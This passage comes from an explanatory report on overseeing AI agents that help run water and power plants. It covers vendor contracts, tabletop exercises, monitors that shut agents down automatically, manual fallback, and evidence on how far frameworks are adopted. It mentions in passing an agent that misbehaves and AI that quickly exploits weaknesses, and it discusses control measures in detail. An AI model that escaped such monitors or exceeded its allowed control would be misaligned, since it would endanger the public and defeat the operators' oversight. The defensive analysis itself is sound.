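Participants also pointed out that vendors, resellers and cloud companies may control the records and the means of repair. Besides notice of incidents, they wanted contracts to include audit rights, commitments on evidence and clear lines of communication along the whole supply chain, ExecutiveGov reported. For the utility's agent, the terms might include:

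- a telephone number that a qualified person answers at night
- notice before the vendor changes the language model, with time to test the new version
- access to the previous version for a fixed period after each change
- prompts, outputs and command records kept for at least a year, and handed over within a day of an incident
- the vendor's promise to obtain matching terms from the AI company

The second and third terms would have helped most on Tuesday night. With a week's notice, the utility could have tested the new version against its own records before the storm.

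A contract should also limit what a supplier may do on its own. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to define, for example, whether a service provider may switch off a service immediately to contain an incident. If the agent misbehaved at another utility, the vendor might disable it everywhere within minutes. That would protect most customers, but a plant whose controllers relied on the agent's instructions could be left without a set-point. The contract should let the vendor act, and the utility should make sure its controllers return to the old calculation whenever the agent stops sending instructions.

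A small utility may struggle to get these terms from a large vendor on its own, but it has a better chance if it buys jointly with other utilities. A vendor that has already agreed to the same terms with a bank would also have little reason to refuse.

### Exercises with AI scenarios

CISA's playbook drew on two *tabletop exercises*, in which participants talk through an invented incident. CISA held the first in June 2024 and the second, about an incident at a financial firm, that September. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* says the exercises aimed to find opportunities to share information, agree how companies and government should work together, and identify areas for joint operations. CISA does not appear to have published how long participants took to recognise the fault, or whether anyone present had the authority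 to stop the AI.

*Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2026) draws on real incidents and reports that the Amazon Web Services customers who respond fastest have listed the accounts their AI systems use, started collecting the right logs, and decided in advance how to contain a failure. They don't have more tools or larger teams than other customers, who improvise and sometimes do more damage than the attacker did. This is the judgement of an experienced responder whose team works on cloud systems, and Saul gives no figures to support it. It does agree with what the Tuesday example would require.

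CoSAI recommends a tabletop exercise every quarter, along with practical drills in which staff measure their response times. An AI engineer and a security analyst could hold a useful discussion without ever entering a plant. The utility's version should include the night shift, and it should measure a few things that a discussion can't settle:

- the minutes from the first alarm to a safe dose without the agent
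- whether staff can name and suspend every account the agent uses
- whether the vendor answers the telephone at 3 a.m. and can produce the agent's prompts

Staff can test the last item on any night without affecting the plant. If the vendor needs three days to find the records, the utility will learn this before a real incident.

### Should a monitor shut the AI down automatically?

Workshop participants warned that attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, which sells equipment and security services to power companies, describes the mismatch in POWER as "minutes to exploit, months to recover". He says an AI needs 15 minutes to find and exploit a weakness. He cites no evidence for this figure, but it is close to the 16 minutes in Booz Allen's test. The October 2026 practices for AI developers therefore call for mechanisms to block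 or terminate agents quickly, as National Law Review explains.

Stopping an AI agent suddenly can cause harm even in an office. Saul gives examples in which stopping an agent corrupts data that other systems rely on, or restoring an older model breaks the services that depend on it. In a plant, the harm can be physical. If an agent is switching from one pump to another and a monitor stops it after it closes one valve but before it opens the other, a pump may push against a closed valve. Engineers should therefore arrange the agent's tasks so that the plant is safe after every step, or let the controller finish the sequence when the agent is stopped.

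Let p be the share of alarms that are real, S the loss each stop causes, and W the loss a stop prevents if the alarm is real. Automatic shutdown is worthwhile, on average, when p × W is greater than S, or equivalently when p is greater than S/W. The figures in the table are invented.

| Automatic action | Cost of each stop | Harm prevented if the alarm is real | Share of alarms that must be real |
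|---|---|---|---|
| Pause an office chatbot | €50 | €10,000 | 0.5% |
| Stop the plant's pumps | €20,000 | €100,000 | 20% |
| Return dosing to the old calculation | €200 | €100,000 | 0.2% |

Only about 2% of the alarms from the monitor that checked the tank every minute were real. With that monitor, automatic shutdown would be worthwhile in the office, and also in the plant if it switched dosing to the old calculation. If it stopped the plant's pumps, it would do more harm than good.

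People who favour automatic shutdown and people who fear it in a plant can agree on letting a monitor take control away from the AI at once, as runtime assurance does, while a person decides whether to stop the process. They still disagree about cases where no simpler controller can do the job. A hospital that schedules its operating theatres with AI can go back to a whiteboard, but a future grid that relied on AI to balance millions of batteries might have no fallback. The operator would have to build one before depending on the AI, or keep the AI's role small enough to do without.

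Saul suggests preparing a decision tree for each component, listing the ways to contain it, the downsides of each and the person who may accept them. For the utility's agent, the first branch could require whoever is on shift to remove the agent's control if the chlorine level is outside its safe range, and to tell the manager afterwards.

### Keeping the ability to run without AI

Manual operation has worked in serious incidents. In December 2015 attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the control systems of three electricity companies. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. The incident did not involve AI, but the recovery depended on equipment that people could still work by hand and staff who knew how to do it, and a plant that uses AI can lose both.

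Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* explains the difficulty. People lose skills when they only watch a machine, yet they usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. At the utility, the agent would handle hundreds of quiet nights, and the shift worker would have to take over during a storm with little recent practice.

Some of the best evidence that AI in particular can weaken people's skills comes from medicine. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that points out possible growths. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop, and looking for growths is a different task from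 setting a pump at a plant. Still, the drop appeared within months, which should worry an operator that plans to rely on skills its staff learned years ago.

Drills can slow the loss of manual skills, but a plant needs more of them than managers may think. If the utility has 12 shift workers and holds one manual-dosing drill a quarter, with a different person in charge each time, each worker leads a drill once every three years. With monthly drills, each worker would lead one a year. The utility could instead run one ordinary shift a week without the agent, so that everyone gets regular practice. Those shifts would be somewhat less efficient, but staff would also find out whether the old calculation and the manual controls still work.

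Practice on calm days won't prepare staff for a storm that muddies the water while a sensor is failing. They can rehearse this combination on the utility's red-teaming simulator, which already includes the storm.

Simonovich advises operators to routinely save system settings that are known to be safe, so that they can restore them after an attack. The utility can do this for its controllers and its old dosing calculation, but not for a language model that runs on the AI company's servers. Its fallback therefore has to work without a language model.

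## Are the frameworks being used?

A water utility can now find official advice on testing its AI agent, logging what the agent does and keeping a way to run without it. Few public figures show how many utilities follow any of it. Better evidence comes from ordinary cybersecurity, where US water utilities have had mostly voluntary guidance and the power grid has had mandatory standards since 2008.

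### How far each framework has got

Companies can endorse a framework without using it. BP contributed to the nine-agency principles for OT, and six AI companies signed the White House accord, but neither shows that anyone has changed how a plant runs. For many of the frameworks in the table, endorsement is still the best available evidence of use.

| Instrument | Issuer | Date | Status in early December 2026 | Best evidence of use |
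|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure profile | NIST | April 2026 | Proposed | None possible yet |
| Cyber AI Profile | NIST | December 2025 | Proposed | More than 6,500 people joined the drafting community |
| AI specifications for aviation | EASA | November 2025 | Proposed | None possible yet |
| Cyber incident reporting rule | CISA | April 2024 (draft) | Proposed | None possible yet |
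| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | January 2023 | Voluntary guidance | The Treasury's framework builds on it, and Montana's law names it |
| Roles and responsibilities framework | DHS | November 2024 | Voluntary guidance, possibly abandoned | AI and infrastructure executives advised on it |
| AI cybersecurity playbook | CISA | January 2025 | Voluntary guidance | Two exercises before publication |
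| Principles for AI in OT | Nine agencies | December 2025 | Voluntary guidance | BP and other companies contributed |
| Financial services AI framework | US Treasury | February 2026 | Voluntary guidance | More than 100 institutions helped develop it |
| White House accord | White House and six companies | September 2026 | Voluntary commitment | Signatures only |
| Practices for control incidents | NIST, NSA and CISA | October 2026 | Voluntary guidance | OpenAI had already taken some similar steps |
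| Supervisory framework for AI in banks | OCC | November 2026 | Guidance for examiners | Examiners were already asking about AI, according to unnamed sources |
| Change control plans for medical devices | FDA | August 2025 | In documented use | The FDA has authorised devices with such plans |
| Right to Compute Act | Montana | April 2025 | Legally binding | No known enforcement, and no penalty to enforce |
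| AI Act duties for infrastructure AI | EU | 2024, amended 2026 | Binding from December 2027 | None yet |
| Grid cybersecurity standards | NERC and FERC | From 2008 | Enforced | Audits and fines |

Only the grid standards are enforced, and they are not specific to AI. The FDA can document the use of change control plans because it decides on each application. Nobody keeps a similar record of whether utilities act on the nine-agency principles, for example by buying a second chlorine analyser, so the lack of evidence of use doesn't mean that operators ignore the advice.

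US agencies have struggled to measure adoption of an earlier framework, NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that most infrastructure sectors had taken steps towards adopting it, but no lead agency had adequate measures of adoption, according to PubKGroup's *Agencies Haven't Gauged Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Thoroughly, Says GAO*. Officials blamed the framework's voluntary nature. By 2022, eight years after NIST first published the framework, GAO found that agencies had determined the extent of adoption in only three of the sixteen sectors. Adoption of the AI frameworks could also go unmeasured.

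### What surveys can and can't show

*If AI is compromised, what fails next in critical energy operations?*, by Dario Perfettibile of Kiteworks, reports results from a survey by the company, which sells data-security products. The survey found that 9% of energy organisations conduct AI red-teaming exercises. Only 14% have an incident playbook specific to AI, 13 percentage points below the average for all industries.

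Perfettibile doesn't give the sample size, but his percentages suggest it was very small. All nine exact figures for energy organisations match whole numbers out of 22: two is 9%, three is 14%, and so on up to eleven, which is 50%. A few larger samples, such as 44, would also fit, but most would have produced at least one percentage that isn't possible with 22 respondents.

If the sample was 22 organisations, the red-teaming figure represents two of them, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 29%. The interval for playbooks is about 3% to 35%, which includes the all-industry average of 27%. A sample that small couldn't show that energy companies are behind other industries, though it would still suggest that most of them don't red-team their AI.

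A bigger sample could still be biased, because organisations with good practices may be more willing to answer. Suppose 1,000 utilities use AI and 100 of them red-team it. If 40 of those 100 reply to a survey, but only 90 of the other 900 do, 31% of the replies will come from utilities that red-team, although only 10% of all the utilities do. The smallest utilities may not reply at all, because the person who would fill in the survey also has to run the plant.

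Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. One company may count an afternoon spent trying to trick an office chatbot as red-teaming, while another counts only tests with a simulated plant. A useful survey would record when the operator last tested a named system, in what environment, and whether the system failed.

Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, writes in the company's *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026) that operators are starting to move AI from supporting roles into the control of equipment, with some early deployments of agents. He says operators are considering agents for sites including battery, solar and wind farms. He also says that too many organisations don't monitor their OT networks, sometimes because they wrongly assume that their IT monitoring covers them. Lee is describing what he has seen among customers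 and others in the industry. He gives no figures and Dragos sells OT monitoring, so his account is better evidence that these uses exist than of how common they are.

### GAO's audit of AI risk assessments

An executive order of October 2023 required the lead federal agencies, which advise operators on AI, to assess the risks of AI in their sectors. They gave their first assessments to DHS by January 2024. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined 17 of these, covering 16 sectors and one subsector, and found that none fully covered all six activities that a sound assessment needs.

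All the assessments identified possible uses of AI in the sectors. But none measured the level of risk by combining an event's likelihood with the harm it would do, so the agencies couldn't fully match remedies to risks. An assessment of the water utility, for example, could have listed both a wrong chlorine dose and a badly written work order without showing which mattered more. The agencies pointed out that they had only 90 days to do the work. GAO attributed much of the problem to incomplete instructions from DHS.

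GAO's audit shows that in 2024 the government could not tell operators which AI risks to deal with first. GAO didn't inspect any plants, so the audit doesn't show whether operators manage AI well.

### Money and staff at small utilities

CBS News reports in *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* that the United States has 152,000 public water systems. Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky write in *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026) that about 45,000 serve 3,300 people or fewer. They also write, citing a senator's press release, that about 80% of water systems lack even basic cybersecurity. Utilities that can't afford staff for basic tasks such as changing default passwords are unlikely to build a simulated river to test an AI agent.

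Federal help reaches a small share of water systems. In 2025 the EPA found weaknesses at 277 water systems and eliminated 350 vulnerabilities, according to WaterWorld's *EPA addresses hundreds of cybersecurity vulnerabilities at U.S. water systems in 2025*. At that rate, the agency would need about 180 years to help each of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems once. The EPA also announced over $9 million in grants that August, but these were for midsize and large systems.

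Volunteers may reach some of the others. DEF CON Franklin sends volunteer hackers to help utilities. In August 2026 it and the National Rural Water Association opened a centre for utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people, according to Farmington Voice's *Lawmakers Push New Funding After Cyberattacks on Water Utilities*. A volunteer could help the water utility list its agent's accounts or take a controller off the internet, but probably couldn't run its storm tests every time the vendor changes the model.

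### CISA's smaller workforce

CISA co-wrote the OT principles and the practices for control incidents, runs red-team exercises and will enforce the incident reporting rule, but it now has fewer staff. Its workforce fell 28%, from about 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 that December, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*. Bhakta (2026) reported in *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* that the cuts included members of its red teams.

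A lapse in DHS funding in early 2026 made the shortage worse. By March only about 40% of CISA's staff were working, and the agency had paused planned meetings with critical partners, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Loses Workers as DHS Shutdown Drags On, Acting Director Says*. The lapse also delayed the incident reporting rule, which had already missed its legal deadline of October 2025. CISA moved its public meetings on the rule from the spring to June, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026*.

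CISA has since started to rebuild. In late November the White House said the agency had added more than 200 people to essential roles and expected over 400 more in the coming months, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. If all 600 joined and nobody else left, CISA would have about 2,990 staff, still 9% fewer than in January 2025. New staff would also need time to learn the work of the specialists who left.

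However, the administration's 2027 budget proposal would remove about 900 posts and cut CISA's funding by around $700 million, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*. The remaining staff may not prioritize AI in plants. In its October 2026 strategic plan, CISA promises guidance on suppliers but mentions AI only briefly, as Geller (2026) reported in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*.

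### Fewer places to confer, and a law about to expire

DHS ended the memberships of its AI advisory board in January 2025 and does not appear to have replaced the board. That year it also abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, through which companies had conferred with the government. *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts and infrastructure operators objected.

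In the summer of 2026, CISA set up a successor called ANCHOR-CI. It has four types of council and will run for an initial two years, which DHS may extend (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). Companies have a forum again, but without the old council's liability protections.

Large companies have also expanded their own forum, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. It had nearly 50 members in six sectors, including Duke Energy and Southern Company, according to T&D World's *Cross-Industry Response*. Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs* reports that on 25 November, chief executives from six more sectors joined and the alliance published guidance on preparing for attackers who use AI. With twelve sectors, the alliance would also be a good place to compare failures of AI inside plants,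 though a town's water utility would have to rely on larger companies to pass on what they learned.

The federal law that protects companies when they share cyber threat information expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. Congress renewed it retroactively in February after an earlier lapse, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). If the law lapses again, a lawyer can't promise that Congress will renew it retroactively.

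The House has passed a ten-year extension in its annual defence bill, which would also add a definition of AI to the law. The Senate failed to open debate on its own defence bill in July, by 50 votes to 46, MeriTalk reported. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, has separately held up a long renewal because he wants it to address free speech, according to Federal News Network. Most other lawmakers in both parties support renewal, so companies are more likely to face repeated short extensions than to lose the law permanently.

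### Changes of administration

Some work on AI risk has stopped because of a federal policy review. In December 2024, GAO recommended that DHS quickly correct its instructions for the sector assessments. DHS agreed, but in March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of federal infrastructure policy, and DHS told GAO that no one could develop new sector assessments until the review ended. As of July 2026, DHS expected to finish by 31 March 2027, more than two years after it accepted the recommendation.

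Changes like this give operators a reason to wait. A utility that organised its AI programme around the DHS framework in November 2024 would have lost the department's visible support within about three months, while the controllers in its plant may last 20 years. NIST's framework, however, has lasted through one change of president so far, and the nine-agency principles and the control-incident practices both appeared under the current president. For an operator, building on NIST's categories is less risky than building on a single department's programme.

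### Water and electricity compared

In late July 2026, hackers began attacking the controllers that run pumps and valves at US water systems. They changed passwords and network addresses, which locked staff out. CISA counted more than 100 exposed systems that the hackers targeted, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* (Turan, 2026) reports that the attacks affected more than 30 community systems in Minnesota alone. Some utilities lost water pressure or had flooding. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* reports that officials suspected Iran-backed hackers.

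The damage was limited. In Braham, a Minnesota city of fewer than 2,000 people, hackers shut down the controls for the treatment plant and well, and the city asked residents to save water until staff restored the system hours later. By 10 August, nobody had reported a major drinking-water safety problem, though some utilities told customers to boil water as a precaution (Willson, 2026, *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*). Other utilities ran their plants by hand for long periods.

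The attacks targeted controllers that anyone could reach over the internet, and did not exploit AI in the plants. Michael Garcia, a former CISA official, told Willson that the missing protections were basic and that experts had known about them "for, honestly, decades". Voluntary guidance had recommended them for much of that time, but lawmakers had avoided requiring them for about two decades, mainly because they did not want to burden the smallest systems.

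The grid has had binding standards and auditors. FERC reported in 2024 that most of the cybersecurity measures its staff had audited met the mandatory requirements. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025) reports that staff reached much the same result the next year, but also found possible violations and remaining security risks. In 2019 one power company agreed to pay a $10 million penalty for 127 violations.

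These results favour mandatory rules, but the water attacks show what happened when hackers tried to get in, while the audits show whether companies followed a set of standards. FERC's *2025 Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) covers only "several" organisations, and the audits are not public. A power company can pass an audit and still have a weakness the standards don't address, such as drift in an AI model.

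The two sectors also differ in ways that would matter even if their rules were the same:

- NERC's standards apply to fewer than 2,000 organisations, most of them much larger than a typical water utility.
- Many power companies can add the cost of compliance to customers' bills with a regulator's approval, while a town council that raises water rates has to face its voters.
- A failure at one power company can spread across the grid, so its neighbours want it to be secure. A water failure usually stays local.
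- NERC's standards cover power plants and high-voltage lines but leave out most of the local network, so a small town's power lines may have no more federal cybersecurity rules than its water pumps.

These differences helped the grid get mandatory rules, so the rules don't fully explain its better security. Comparing sites within one survey reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In 2025 SANS, the cybersecurity training organisation, surveyed more than 300 people who work in industrial security. Regulated sites reported about as many incidents as other sites, but roughly half as many financial losses and safety effects. The respondents were volunteers, and regulated sites tend to be richer, but the finding suggests that regulation may do more to limit damage than to keep attackers out.

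The record of water utilities suggests that legal requirements are not enough without enforcement. A 2018 federal law requires utilities serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and prepare emergency plans. Although the law had been binding for years, over 70% of the systems EPA inspectors visited from September 2023 had broken its basic requirements, some by leaving whole sections out of their plans. The grid's advantage therefore seems to come from having rules, inspectors and money together, whereas Montana's AI law provides only the rule.

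The comparison is most useful for AI duties that are as easy to check as an exposed controller. An inspector can see whether a utility has listed its AI systems, can switch them off and has practised running without them. The grid's record is less useful for questions that require judgement, such as whether the chlorine model has been tested on enough simulated storms.

The American Water Works Association (AWWA), which represents water professionals and utilities, was one of the two associations that fought the EPA's 2023 inspection order, but it is open to federal cybersecurity rules for water. After the July attacks, AWWA (2026) repeated its support for nationwide minimum requirements, as long as water professionals helped to shape them and they took account of differences between utilities. The next day AWWA (2026) asked Congress to create an independent organisation to develop them under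 EPA oversight, much as NERC writes grid standards under FERC.

A bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar would instead let the EPA itself require utilities to fix weaknesses it finds. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for water, told Willson that utilities needed more resources. Congress does not appear to have passed either proposal by early December. Both would give the sector a body with the power to set minimum requirements and check that utilities meet them, which it now lacks, though neither was written for AI. If that body exempted systems serving 3,300 people or fewer, as the 2018 law does, some 45,000 utilities would still depend on voluntary guidance and whatever help they could find.
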